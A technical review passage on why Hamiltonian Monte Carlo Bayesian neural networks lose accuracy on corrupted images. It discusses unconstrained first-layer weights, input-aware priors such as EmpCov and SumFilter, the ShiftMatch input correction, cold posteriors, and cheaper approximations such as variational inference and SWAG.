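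Izmailov and colleagues argue that good uncertainty should not mean having little idea about an image that is slightly noisy but still easy to recognise. On that view the average's 0.54 is too uncertain, although one could defend it as reflecting ignorance about an input unlike any in training. Their argument is persuasive for photographs, where people know that a faint speckle doesn't turn a frog into a ship, but the network's prior does not contain that knowledge.

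For other data, the Gaussian prior may be more sensible. If a machine's warning light stayed off throughout training and then comes on, the model should become much less confident, even though the training data look the same as for a pixel that was always black. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, compare two priors. The EmpCov prior makes weights small along directions in which the inputs barely vary. Zellner's g-prior, an older proposal from regression, makes them large there, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. Wang and Aitchison suspect that EmpCov suits images and that the g-prior suits useful features measured on very different scales.

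An independent Gaussian prior on the weights isn't neutral, because its meaning depends on the units of the inputs. Recording x₂ in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger, so the same prior on w implies ten times the effect. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) argues more broadly that priors on weights don't distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones. That is true of a fixed Gaussian, but a prior built from the training inputs can make this distinction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the test input as well.

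A different prior can make the average robust without giving up Bayesian averaging. In the worked example, suppose the prior gives a 90% probability to x₂ having no effect and 10% to w coming from N(0, 1). The training data do not change these probabilities. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the posterior average is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.54, or about 0.16, and the predicted class is correct.

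## Small-network experiments that test the explanation

If free weights cause the damage, a corruption should hurt the HMC average when it adds variation in directions where the training images barely vary, and otherwise do little extra harm. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to sample in one to three hours. On MNIST they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They also trained the convolutional design on CIFAR-10.

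Each experiment used a single HMC chain of 100 iterations, and the first 10 were discarded. For the fully connected network, an iteration usually took 10,000 leapfrog steps, so one chain needed about a million passes over the training set. The HMC average was compared with a single SGD-trained network, which served as the MAP solution, and with an ensemble of 10 such networks. No method used data augmentation.

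This comparison is cleaner than the 2021 benchmark in some ways. The networks use ReLU, which the result about growing inputs requires. The weight decay of 100 matches HMC's prior variance of 1/100, so the MAP network approximates the peak of the same posterior.

### Weights along low-variance components

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the training images and orders them by how much the images vary along each. On MNIST, the last components have almost no variance or none. Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights onto every component and compared the spread of the projections with the prior's.

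Along the low-variance components, the sampled weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. This held for different prior scales. When a hidden unit's 784 incoming weights are plotted as an image, the MAP weights form a smooth pattern that fades to zero near the border, and the HMC weights look like random noise.

Where the images do not vary at all, the lemma guarantees this result for a correct sampler, so a match there is mainly a check on the HMC chain. Directions with a little variance, which the exact results do not cover, are more informative. The convolutional network probably tests these. Its filters act on patches of 5×5 pixels, and MNIST contains about 47 million such patches (784 in each of 60,000 images), so no combination of the 25 pixels is likely to be exactly constant. The sampled filter weights along the lowest-variance patch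 components still followed the prior.

The projections cover only the first layer. That layer holds about three quarters of the parameters in the fully connected network, but only 156 parameters in the convolutional one. Nobody measured free directions in the later layers.

### Noise in chosen directions

Random weights do harm only when the inputs change in the directions those weights respond to. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the MNIST test images, first along only the 50 lowest-variance components and then along the 50 highest. Noise along the lowest-variance components reduced the accuracy of the HMC average but hardly affected MAP, while noise along the highest-variance components affected both about equally.

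I think this comparison is the strongest evidence for the explanation because it uses the same samples and the same kind of noise and changes only the noise's direction. If HMC samples were fragile in general, their average should have done worse than MAP along the high-variance components too. But Izmailov and colleagues report the test only for MNIST, whose black borders provide unusually many constant directions. Photographs fill the whole frame, so such directions may matter less there.

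### Which corruptions do harm

Ordinary corruptions change an image in many directions at once. Izmailov and colleagues therefore projected corrupted MNIST images, and patches of those images, onto the principal components of the clean training data. Gaussian noise increased the variance by a similar amount along every component. Moving the digit sideways left the distribution of the patches unchanged. The HMC model average for the convolutional network was very robust to this movement, but its accuracy was 32.7% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.

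For the fully connected network, whole images matter, not patches. Its percentage accuracies on clean and corrupted MNIST digits were as follows.

| Test images | MAP | HMC | HMC minus MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 98.2 | −0.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | −27.4 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 | −28.3 |
| Scale | 77.6 | 69.5 | −8.1 |
| Canny edges | 68.0 | 63.3 | −4.7 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 |
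| Stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 | +0.7 |

The two large gaps are too big for the short chain to explain. Extending it from 100 to 1,200 samples raised accuracy from 22.3% to 23.4% under brightness, from 90.7% to 91.3% under impulse noise, and from 34.8% to 38.0% under stripe. The gaps of four to eight points are less certain because they come from a single chain, and Sharma and colleagues found that one of the three chains in the 2021 benchmark was less robust than the other two.

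Brightness fits the explanation for the fully connected network, since it raises pixels that were black in every training image. The convolutional network is harder to explain. With a Laplace prior, its HMC average did no better than random guessing under both brightness and fog, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. These corruptions raise the average pixel value by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations, respectively. But the average brightness of a patch already varies widely in clean MNIST, between the background and the pen strokes, so the training data constrain how the filters respond to it. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the failure to a related but separate weakness in the sum of each filter's weights, which determines how far a uniform change in brightness shifts the filter's output. A large enough shift can push every output below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero.

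On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network reproduced the pattern of the 2021 benchmark. The HMC average was more accurate than the ensemble on clean images but less accurate than a single MAP network on most corruptions at intensity 4, including all four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle). Averaged over the corruptions, HMC had better log-likelihood and calibration than MAP, but under heavy corruption it was much worse than the ensemble on both measures. On impulse noise and pixelation at the highest intensity, it was also worse than MAP on both.

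### New data sets and very small training sets

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on house numbers from SVHN, cropped and converted to grey. The convolutional HMC average was nearly 20 points less accurate than both MAP and the ensemble, whereas the fully connected networks all performed about the same. Photographs of house numbers contain textures that MNIST patches lack, so the convolutional result is consistent with free directions reducing HMC's accuracy. This explanation would not predict the fully connected result unless those networks transfer so badly to photographs that there was little accuracy left to lose.

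They tested the CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs, using only the nine classes that the two sets share. HMC beat MAP but was well behind the ensemble. Averaging therefore helped under this shift, and averaging networks trained from different random starts helped more than averaging posterior samples. The experiment doesn't show whether free directions caused the difference, because nobody measured how much STL-10 images differ from CIFAR-10 images along the low-variance components.

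A very small training set should produce the same problem even without corruption. Fifty images leave most first-layer directions unconstrained, and ordinary test digits will vary along many of them. With 50 training images, the fully connected network scored 66.4% with MAP and 53.4% with HMC. With 100 images the scores were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal, at 90.2% and 90.3%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that 1,000 images already reveal most of the directions in which digits vary.

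The explanation predicts this trend, but so do others. With few labels, the data constrain all the weights only weakly, which may also make posterior samples poor.

### Are the samples simply worse?

In the original HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues suggested a different cause, pointing out that posterior samples fit the training data less well than SGD solutions do. Averaging more than makes up for this on clean images, but they argued that on noisy images the individual networks become too inaccurate for averaging to compensate. In the fully connected MNIST network, under noise with a standard deviation of 3, a trained network scored nearly 60% and a single HMC sample about 20%. In the follow-up, an average of 90 samples scored 43.2% at the same noise level. If the two sets of runs are comparable, averaging more than doubled the accuracy of a single sample but did not match the trained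 network.

The two accounts overlap, because random first-layer weights would make a single sample inaccurate under noise. They differ on whether poor fit to the training data causes this inaccuracy. Two posterior samples that differ only along free directions have exactly the same training loss but can respond very differently to noise, so poor fit can't explain errors that arise along those directions. Poor fit also doesn't explain why HMC did as well as MAP when the noise lay along the high-variance components.

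Training without weight decay also leaves the free weights random, even though it involves no sampling. Izmailov and colleagues found that smaller starting weights make SGD networks trained this way more robust, which supports the free-weight account. The test is imperfect because the size of the starting weights also affects what the network learns in other directions.

Wang and Aitchison provide evidence from the larger network. They reused the 2021 HMC samples unchanged and matched the statistics of corrupted images to those of the training data. This beat plain deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C, although it requires a batch of corrupted images. If the samples were simply bad networks, they would be unlikely to recover so well.

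One version of the sample-quality explanation is that posterior samples lie in sharper regions of the loss than SGD solutions do. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss of a 56-layer residual network around a trained solution and found that Gaussian noise in the images raised the loss less at that solution than at randomly chosen points nearby. These points were not posterior samples, so the plot supports this explanation only indirectly.

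### What happens when the posterior is cooled

Tempering seems to offer a direct test of sample quality. A posterior at temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

and at T below 1 it concentrates on weights that fit the data better. In the original study, HMC at T = 10⁻³ performed about as well as SGD on noisy MNIST digits. Changing the scale of the prior at T = 1 did not close the gap. Izmailov and colleagues took the effect of cooling as evidence that the ordinary samples were of low quality.

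But cooling also shrinks the free weights. The likelihood doesn't depend on a free weight u, so only the prior affects its distribution. For a Gaussian prior with variance α²,

p(u)^(1/T) ∝ exp(−u²/(2α²T))

A free weight has a Gaussian distribution with variance α²T. With α = 0.1, lowering T from 1 to 10⁻³ reduces its standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.003. Both accounts therefore predict that cooling will help against noise, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

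The failure of a different prior scale does not rule out free weights as the explanation either. The cold posterior in this example equals an ordinary posterior with a prior variance of 10⁻⁵ and every training example counted 1,000 times. The repeated data hold the useful weights in place while the narrow prior shrinks the free ones. Narrowing the prior that far without repeating the data shrinks the useful weights too.

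A better test would sharpen the likelihood and leave the prior unchanged, so that samples fit the training data better but free weights keep their full prior variance. If HMC stayed fragile under noise, poor fit could not be the main cause. Neither HMC study reports this experiment. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) calls this version "tempered" and reserves "cold" for sharpening both the likelihood and the prior.

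In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues tested cold posteriors on more corruptions, sampling the fully connected MNIST network at temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The two lower temperatures improved results a lot on noise but not much on the other corruptions. In their main comparison, a temperature of 0.01 worsened the results on brightness and stripe and hardly changed the average over all corruptions. If poor fit were the general problem, cooling should have helped much more widely.

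The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with the free-weight account. Under that account, cooling should shrink the weights attached to black pixels and so bring the fully connected network closer to MAP's 50.6%. Marek and colleagues explain that a posterior approaches a deep ensemble as T goes to zero. The short cold chains may not have reached the kind of solutions that SGD finds, but no published experiment has tested this.

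On CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature to 0.01 helped against noise, but it gave only a marginal gain across all corruptions and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. This test was weaker than it appears because the cold runs used a prior variance of 1/3, while the ordinary runs used 1/100. The free weights in the cold runs therefore had a variance of 1/300, so their standard deviation fell only from 0.1 to 0.058, whereas the same temperature reduced it from 0.1 to 0.01 on MNIST.

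### The dispute over cold posteriors

Earlier debate about cold posteriors was mostly about performance on ordinary test data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a small-batch sampler and found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single SGD network. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and log-likelihood. They concluded that something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

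Izmailov and colleagues found no benefit from cooling the posterior with HMC. On IMDB film reviews, they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10 using the code of Wenzel and colleagues, cooling helped only with data augmentation. One explanation is that augmented copies carry more information than the original images alone, but the usual method still counts each image once. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats the temperature as a correction to the effective number of training examples.

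Data augmentation is not the only cause of the cold posterior effect. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) produced the effect separately with augmentation, artificially curated labels and a poor prior. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built augmentation into the model in a principled way and still found that cooling the posterior helped.

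The small-network experiments used no augmentation, and HMC predicted clean images well at T = 1, so the benefit of cooling under noise is largely a separate matter from the one in dispute. Noci and colleagues' work on training-set size connects the two. They trained on random subsets of different sizes and found that cooling helped more with fewer examples, when the prior has more influence. HMC's poor accuracy with 50 MNIST images fits this result, and both suggest that the Gaussian prior does the most harm where the data provide the least information.

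### A misleading feature in the training data

Shift-MNIST reverses the problem by removing a clue at test time. In the training images, ten altered pixels match the class labels perfectly. A network that relies on these pixels will fail on the test images, although the digits are just as readable. Izmailov and colleagues report the following results.

| Network and score | HMC | Deep ensemble | MAP |
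|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, accuracy (%) | 64.27 | 72.99 | 48.63 |
| Convolutional, log-likelihood | −1.326 | −1.041 | −2.206 |
| Fully connected, accuracy (%) | 90.83 | 88.73 | 88.70 |
| Fully connected, log-likelihood | −0.598 | −0.527 | −0.527 |

In the convolutional network, HMC was almost 16 points more accurate than MAP and about nine points less accurate than the ensemble. MAP's log-likelihood was barely better than −2.303, the value for a uniform guess over ten classes. In the fully connected network, HMC had the highest accuracy but the worst log-likelihood.

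The free-weight explanation does not apply here because the altered pixels vary in the training set and predict the label, so the data strongly constrain their weights. Weight decay does not protect MAP, because large weights on these pixels reduce the training loss. The posterior may narrow around networks that use the wrong feature. Averaging can help if some of these networks rely more on the digit's shape, which may be why HMC and the ensemble both did much better than the single convolutional network.

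## Changing the prior or correcting the inputs

If random weights along free directions cause HMC's poor robustness, making those weights small would prevent the damage, and so would stopping corrupted inputs from reaching them. Izmailov and colleagues took the first approach by changing the prior. Wang and Aitchison took the second, using the 2021 HMC samples unchanged. Both methods improved accuracy on corrupted images, and the cases where they failed show which parts of the explanation are incomplete.

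### A prior shaped by the training inputs

The EmpCov prior, short for empirical covariance, is narrow in the directions where the training inputs barely vary. Suppose preprocessing has given every input feature a mean of zero over the n training images. The covariance matrix of the inputs is then

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / (n − 1)

and the weights w that feed one hidden unit in the first layer have the prior

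w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here α is a scale factor (not the standard deviation it stood for earlier), I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the covariance invertible. The other layers keep their ordinary Gaussian priors.

Now take a free direction, a vector p of length one for which xᵢ·p has the same value k on every training image. Multiplying Σ by p gives

Σp = k (x₁ + … + xₙ) / (n − 1) = 0

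because the inputs sum to zero. The prior variance of the weights along p is therefore pᵀ(αΣ + εI)p = ε. By the same calculation, a principal component along which the inputs have variance σᵢ² gets a prior variance of ασᵢ² + ε.

The training data still don't constrain the weights along p, so the posterior there still equals the prior, but the prior is now narrow. In the earlier illustration of a hidden unit with 100 free directions, noise with a standard deviation of 3 added a random term with the same standard deviation to the unit's input. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the term's standard deviation would shrink to 0.001 × 3 × √100 = 0.03.

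For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the image patches that the filters act on. The prior depends on the training inputs but not their labels, so Izmailov and colleagues consider it valid. Empirical Bayes, by contrast, uses the labels to tune the prior.

Sampling the small networks again with HMC under the EmpCov prior improved results on nearly all the shifts for the fully connected MNIST network and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, most clearly on noise and on the new data sets SVHN and STL-10. Both networks became competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10-C, EmpCov was the only variant of the Bayesian network that consistently matched the ensemble's log-likelihood and calibration. For the convolutional MNIST network, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise.

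These gains support the explanation, but EmpCov isn't a clean test of it, because it also changes the prior in every other first-layer direction. PCA priors, a wider family, give more specific evidence. They use the same principal components but set the variance of the i-th one to αλⁱ + ε, where λ is a decay rate below 1. With λ = 0.9, for example, the αλⁱ term for the 50th component is about 0.5% of α. Faster decay improved accuracy on Gaussian noise and zigzag lines and reduced it on translation and fog. The corruptions that benefited were often those that add more variation along the smallest components, as the free-weight account predicts.

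The PCA family is also useful in practice, because suppressing low-variance directions, as EmpCov does, is harmless only if they have little to do with the label. If the training images show digits on patterned wallpaper, for example, the wallpaper may account for most of the variance. EmpCov would then favour weights that respond to the wallpaper and restrict those that respond to the digit.

### Failures on brightness, contrast and misleading features

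EmpCov barely helped the convolutional MNIST network on brightness and fog, and it slightly reduced accuracy on stripes. On CIFAR-10, the network with this prior was still less accurate than MAP on images with reduced contrast. Lowering the contrast scales down variation already in the image and adds little in new directions, so EmpCov had little to correct.

EmpCov also failed on Shift-MNIST, where ten altered pixels match the labels in training but not at test time. For the fully connected network, it reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and log-likelihood from −0.598 to −1.146. For the convolutional network, accuracy hardly changed and log-likelihood fell from −1.326 to −1.450. The ten pixels contribute heavily to the largest principal components of the training images, so EmpCov allows large weights on them. Predictions then change more when the pixels no longer match the labels.

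The failure on brightness comes from the sum of each filter's weights, as a short calculation shows. A convolutional filter with weights w_ab computes a weighted sum of the pixels x_ab in a patch. If a corruption adds the same amount c to every pixel, the output becomes

Σ w_ab (x_ab + c) = Σ w_ab x_ab + c Σ w_ab

The filter's whole output therefore moves by c times the sum of its weights (ignoring the image border). For a 5×5 filter whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the prior. With c = 1.44, the average shift under MNIST-C's brightness corruption, a typical filter's output would move by about 0.72. A clean patch of standardised pixels contributes only about 0.5, so the shift can be larger than the signal.

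EmpCov can't prevent this, because overall brightness already varies a lot between clean MNIST patches, and EmpCov gives such directions a wide prior.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a second prior, SumFilter, which pulls the sum of each first-layer filter towards zero:

p(w) ∝ N(w; 0, α²I) × Laplace(Σ w_ab; 0, γ²)

where α is a standard deviation again and γ controls how tightly the prior holds the sum. A filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same output however much a uniform shift brightens the patch. With this prior, the convolutional network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST-C corruption except Canny edges and impulse noise, with large gains on brightness and fog. It did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, which EmpCov had nearly doubled. In fully connected networks, SumFilter helped only on brightness and fog.

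The two priors thus correct different faults, so HMC's weakness on corrupted images has at least two causes. SumFilter is less convincing as a general remedy because its designers already knew which corruptions the network had failed on.

### Heavier tails and sparser weights

Changing the shape of the prior without accounting for the inputs did not solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace and Student-t priors, which produce more very small and very large weights than a Gaussian. They also tried a family with density proportional to exp(−‖w‖ᵖ/(2α²)), which includes the Gaussian at p = 2. Some of these priors did better than the Gaussian on particular corruptions. Laplace priors beat MAP on stripes, and Student-t priors matched or beat MAP when the digits were sheared, scaled, rotated or moved. All of them did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. The lemma about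 black pixels implies this result because it holds for independent priors of any shape.

A spike-and-slab prior can do more, because it gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution. Gradient-based samplers such as HMC can't handle the jump at zero. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* instead uses a sampler that moves the weights continuously and holds a weight at zero for a random time each time it reaches zero. On MNIST, weights attached to uninformative pixels were zero in most draws, and the sparse networks could be more robust to input noise than dense ones.

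The protection is only partial. If the prior probability of a nonzero weight is 0.1, a weight on a black pixel still comes from the slab in 10% of posterior draws. The weight's variance is therefore a tenth of the slab's, and its standard deviation is about a third. EmpCov can make both as small as ε allows.

A sparse prior also suits free directions poorly when they combine several pixels. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal in training, it favours draws that put the whole sum of the two weights on one pixel. Noise that raises one pixel and lowers the other then changes the prediction, which it does not do for the MAP solution under a Gaussian prior.

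*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) proposes a prior in which the weights entering a hidden unit share a variance budget, divided among them randomly and unevenly. This links the weights, so the lemma no longer applies. If the weights on informative pixels take up most of the budget, less is left for those on black pixels, so the data could indirectly shrink the free weights. The paper reports robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause an error. That doesn't establish robustness to noise or fog, which are usually much larger changes and don't target the network.

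### A prior that depends on the test input

EmpCov is meant to make a network ignore unfamiliar directions. The adaptive prior in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* has nearly the opposite purpose of making predictions less certain when an input lies far from the training data. The paper's motivating example is a logistic regression with a free direction, a feature that is constant in training and varies at test time.

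The prior for the weights θ depends on the training inputs and on the new input x*. For two classes it is proportional to a product with one factor for each of these inputs:

p(x, θ) × (1 − p(x, θ))

where p(x, θ) is the probability that the network gives to the first class. The factor is largest, at 0.25, when the network is undecided. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Weights that lead to a confident prediction on x* therefore become less plausible before any label is known.

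Penalising confident networks can make a posterior average more confident when those networks disagree with the rest. In the earlier one-hidden-unit network, the average wrongly gave class 1 a probability of 0.54 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10. Multiplying the Gaussian prior on w by the factor for the new input nearly eliminates the draws that gave class 1 a probability close to 1. The average then falls to about 0.18, which makes the prediction correct. EmpCov with a tiny ε would give 0.12, the same as MAP.

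Unlike this toy calculation, the published method trains most of the network normally and treats only the final prediction layer as random, so free directions in the first layer never receive random weights. Because the test inputs are not available during training, the method imitates shifts by drawing small random subsets of the training data. It also penalises large differences in performance between these subsets.

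In tests on three CIFAR-10-C corruptions (defocus blur, glass blur and contrast), the method was more accurate than three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. But 10% of the 5,000 training images already had the corruption, which makes the task easier than the standard benchmark. The paper compares only accuracy on these images, although its main aim is better uncertainty estimates. It does not compare the method with HMC, EmpCov or deep ensembles.

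### Correcting the inputs and keeping the samples

EmpCov requires a new HMC run, so it was tested only on small networks. Wang and Aitchison found a way to use the existing samples of the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. They first showed that EmpCov is equivalent to keeping the ordinary prior and multiplying the inputs by Σ^(1/2), which shrinks the directions that barely vary. This suggested transforming the data instead of the weights.

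Their method, ShiftMatch, gives a batch of test images the same mean and covariance as the training images. Let H be a matrix with one row for each test image and one column for each feature. Write M_test and C_test for the mean and covariance of those features, and M_train and C_train for the same quantities in the training data. The corrected features are

(H − M_test) C_test^(−1/2) C_train^(1/2) + M_train

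The first two factors remove the test mean and give every direction a variance of one. The third factor restores the variances and correlations of the training data, and the last term adds the training mean. The method repeats this at every layer. For images, it treats each channel separately and uses two smaller matrices for correlations along the height and width, because the full covariance would be too large to estimate and invert.

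If H contains the training data, the formula returns the data unchanged. The network's outputs on the training set therefore stay the same, and so do the likelihood and the posterior. The original HMC samples are still valid for the corrected model.

Along a free direction, C_train is zero, so the correction removes everything a corruption has added there. The weights along that direction are still random, but they are multiplied by zero. Along a direction where the training features have standard deviation s and independent noise has standard deviation v, the correction multiplies both signal and noise by s/√(s² + v²). It can't separate them, so noise in high-variance directions still does some harm.

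ShiftMatch is better suited to Gaussian blur, which multiplies each spatial frequency in the image by a fixed factor. If blur halves the strength of one frequency, ShiftMatch doubles it, and with unlimited data the correction would be exact. Translation does not work this way, and ShiftMatch did poorly on translated MNIST digits. Averaged over the 15 MNIST-C corruptions, ShiftMatch still beat EmpCov and an uncorrected ensemble of 50 networks.

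Wang and Aitchison also tested a simpler correction, test-time batch normalization, which matches only the mean and variance of each channel. The table shows how many percentage points each correction added to accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Correction | Intensity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Batch normalization | 4.5 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| HMC | ShiftMatch | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
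| Deep ensemble | Batch normalization | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Deep ensemble | ShiftMatch | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Single SGD network | Batch normalization | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Single SGD network | ShiftMatch | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 13.1 |

Without correction, HMC did worse than the ensemble at every intensity. When both were corrected with ShiftMatch, they performed very similarly. The paper's headline claim, that a Bayesian method convincingly beats plain deep ensembles, is based on comparing corrected HMC with an uncorrected ensemble.

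That result is still important because the same samples that did so badly in 2021, with their weights unchanged, are competitive once the features look like training features again. More room for improvement doesn't fully explain HMC's larger gain, since the single SGD network also had low accuracy on corrupted images but gained about half as much. Conventionally trained networks also get roughly 12 to 13 points of HMC's 24.6-point gain, and the other 12 or so appear to offset a weakness specific to the posterior samples.

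Two results don't fit neatly with an explanation based only on the first layer. Correcting only the input images beat uncorrected HMC but worked much less well than correcting every layer. And batch normalization provided 21.9 of the 24.6 points, even though it can't remove variation from individual free directions within a channel. At the highest intensity, much of the damage therefore seems to reach the later layers as changes in the overall level and scale of their channels. Random first-layer weights could cause such changes, but so could free directions deeper in the network or filters with large weight sums, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

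### What the correction requires

ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, which the original benchmark did not give to any method. A system that must classify a single foggy photograph has no batch from which to estimate C_test. When Wang and Aitchison mixed clean and corrupted images in equal numbers, the correction still raised accuracy for all three methods, but by less. If a batch has an unusual mix of classes, the formula could also treat real differences in content as corruption.

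The training statistics are easier to obtain. Replacing the training images with 2,000 new photographs collected in a similar way reduced accuracy only slightly. The added computation is also modest, with a batch of 10,000 images taking 1.85 seconds instead of 1.15.

Uncorrected deep ensembles had the lowest calibration error although they were not the most accurate, but calibration is difficult to compare when accuracies differ so much. With HMC, ShiftMatch did not make unfamiliar images much harder to detect, even though it makes them resemble training images. The area under the ROC curve barely changed on CIFAR-100 (0.851 without the correction and 0.848 with it) and rose from 0.874 to 0.920 on SVHN.

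### Random units instead of random weights

A third option is to stop treating the weights as random. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) learn a single value for each weight and multiply each hidden unit's output by a random number. A network has far fewer units than weights, so the distribution to learn has far fewer dimensions. Weight decay still shrinks the weights that the data don't constrain, and a weight of zero contributes nothing even when its input is multiplied by a random number.

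The random multipliers also act as a kind of training on corrupted data, because the network has to learn to predict the right label while they disturb the features in each layer. Trinh and colleagues compared a network whose multipliers started with a standard deviation of about 0.16 with one that started at 0.32. On one test image, the wider distribution covered more of the changes that 95 real corruptions produced in the last layer. The network with the wider distribution also had better log-likelihood at every level of corruption, and even on clean images.

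Training tends to narrow the distribution of the multipliers, so the objective includes an added term that rewards spread, with strength γ. This is equivalent to approximating a "hot" posterior, at temperature 1 + γ, whereas the HMC experiments tried cold posteriors. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved as γ increased up to a point, then got worse. The best γ was larger for more severe corruption, but raising it made results on clean images somewhat worse.

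On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), this method had lower error and better log-likelihood than SWAG, than a cyclical small-batch sampler, and than training that seeks flat regions of the loss. SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long as with SWAG, because each step averages the loss over four draws of the multipliers. Trinh and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to avoiding random weights along free directions, but their networks also trained under noise, and the experiments do not measure the two effects separately.

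## Cheaper approximations, larger models and applied data

Few people have the compute for tens of millions of passes over a training set, so nearly everyone who uses a Bayesian neural network relies on an approximation that needs less. Most of these approximations did better than HMC on CIFAR-10-C. The free-weight explanation accounts for much of their robustness and also predicts when they should lose it.

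### Why variational inference mostly escapes

A free direction usually combines several weights, and mean-field variational inference, with its separate Gaussian for each weight, can't represent that kind of freedom.

Take the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal in training, where the data fix only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. Suppose the prior variance is α² and the data determine the sum with a Gaussian error of variance τ². The exact posterior lets w₁ range widely as long as w₂ moves the opposite way. Independent Gaussians can't coordinate like this, so any spread in w₁ would spoil the sum and cost likelihood. The best mean-field solution therefore gives each weight the variance it would have if the other stood still:

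1 / (1/α² + 1/τ²)

With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.01. The difference w₁ − w₂ then has a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.141 under the exact posterior. Noise that raises one pixel and lowers the other does a tenth as much damage under the approximation, because the approximation understates how uncertain w₁ − w₂ remains given the data.

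Izmailov and colleagues make the same argument for linear dependencies in general. They add that a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would match the prior along every free direction and so have the same weakness as HMC. Greater flexibility therefore makes an approximation less robust in this respect.

A pixel that is exactly zero in every training image is an exception. Its weight doesn't affect the likelihood, so the 1/τ² term vanishes and the variance is α², the same as the prior's. A diagonal covariance can represent this free direction perfectly because it is a single weight.

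To test the argument, Izmailov and colleagues ran mean-field variational inference on their fully connected MNIST network. The table compares its accuracy with that of the HMC average and the MAP network. (In their paper the clean column carries the label CIFAR-10 by mistake.)

| Test images | Variational inference (%) | Points above HMC | Points above MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
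| Gaussian noise | 62.5 | +19.3 | −8.1 |
| Brightness | 68.9 | +46.6 | +18.3 |
| Stripe | 47.7 | +12.9 | +13.6 |
| Canny edges | 70.0 | +6.7 | +2.0 |
| Scale | 70.5 | +1.0 | −7.1 |
| Motion blur | 82.2 | +0.1 | −4.5 |

The result for Gaussian noise is as expected from the argument, since the approximation reduces variation along most free directions without eliminating it. The brightness result is harder to explain. Variational inference did far better than HMC, even though increasing brightness changes the black border pixels, where this reduction does not seem to occur.

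Preprocessing may be the reason. If it gave black pixels a constant negative value instead of zero, the data constrain the weights of those pixels jointly with the bias, and the mean-field solution narrows the approximate posterior for each weight.

The free-weight account doesn't explain why variational inference also beat MAP on brightness, stripes and edges. The method trains the network while its weights fluctuate randomly, which may make it more robust to disturbed features, as random multipliers seem to do in Trinh and colleagues' node-based networks. Nobody has separated this effect from the free-weight effect.

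### SWAG and dropout

SWAG fits its Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through after ordinary training. Small-batch noise doesn't move the free weights, and weight decay holds them near zero, so the Gaussian is narrowest in the directions where the exact posterior is widest.

Monte Carlo dropout starts from a MAP-like network whose hidden units are already insensitive to the free directions, and the units that remain after dropout are just as insensitive. Dropout on the inputs, however, can switch off one of two equal pixels during training. The training inputs then vary along the difference between the two pixels, so that direction is no longer free.

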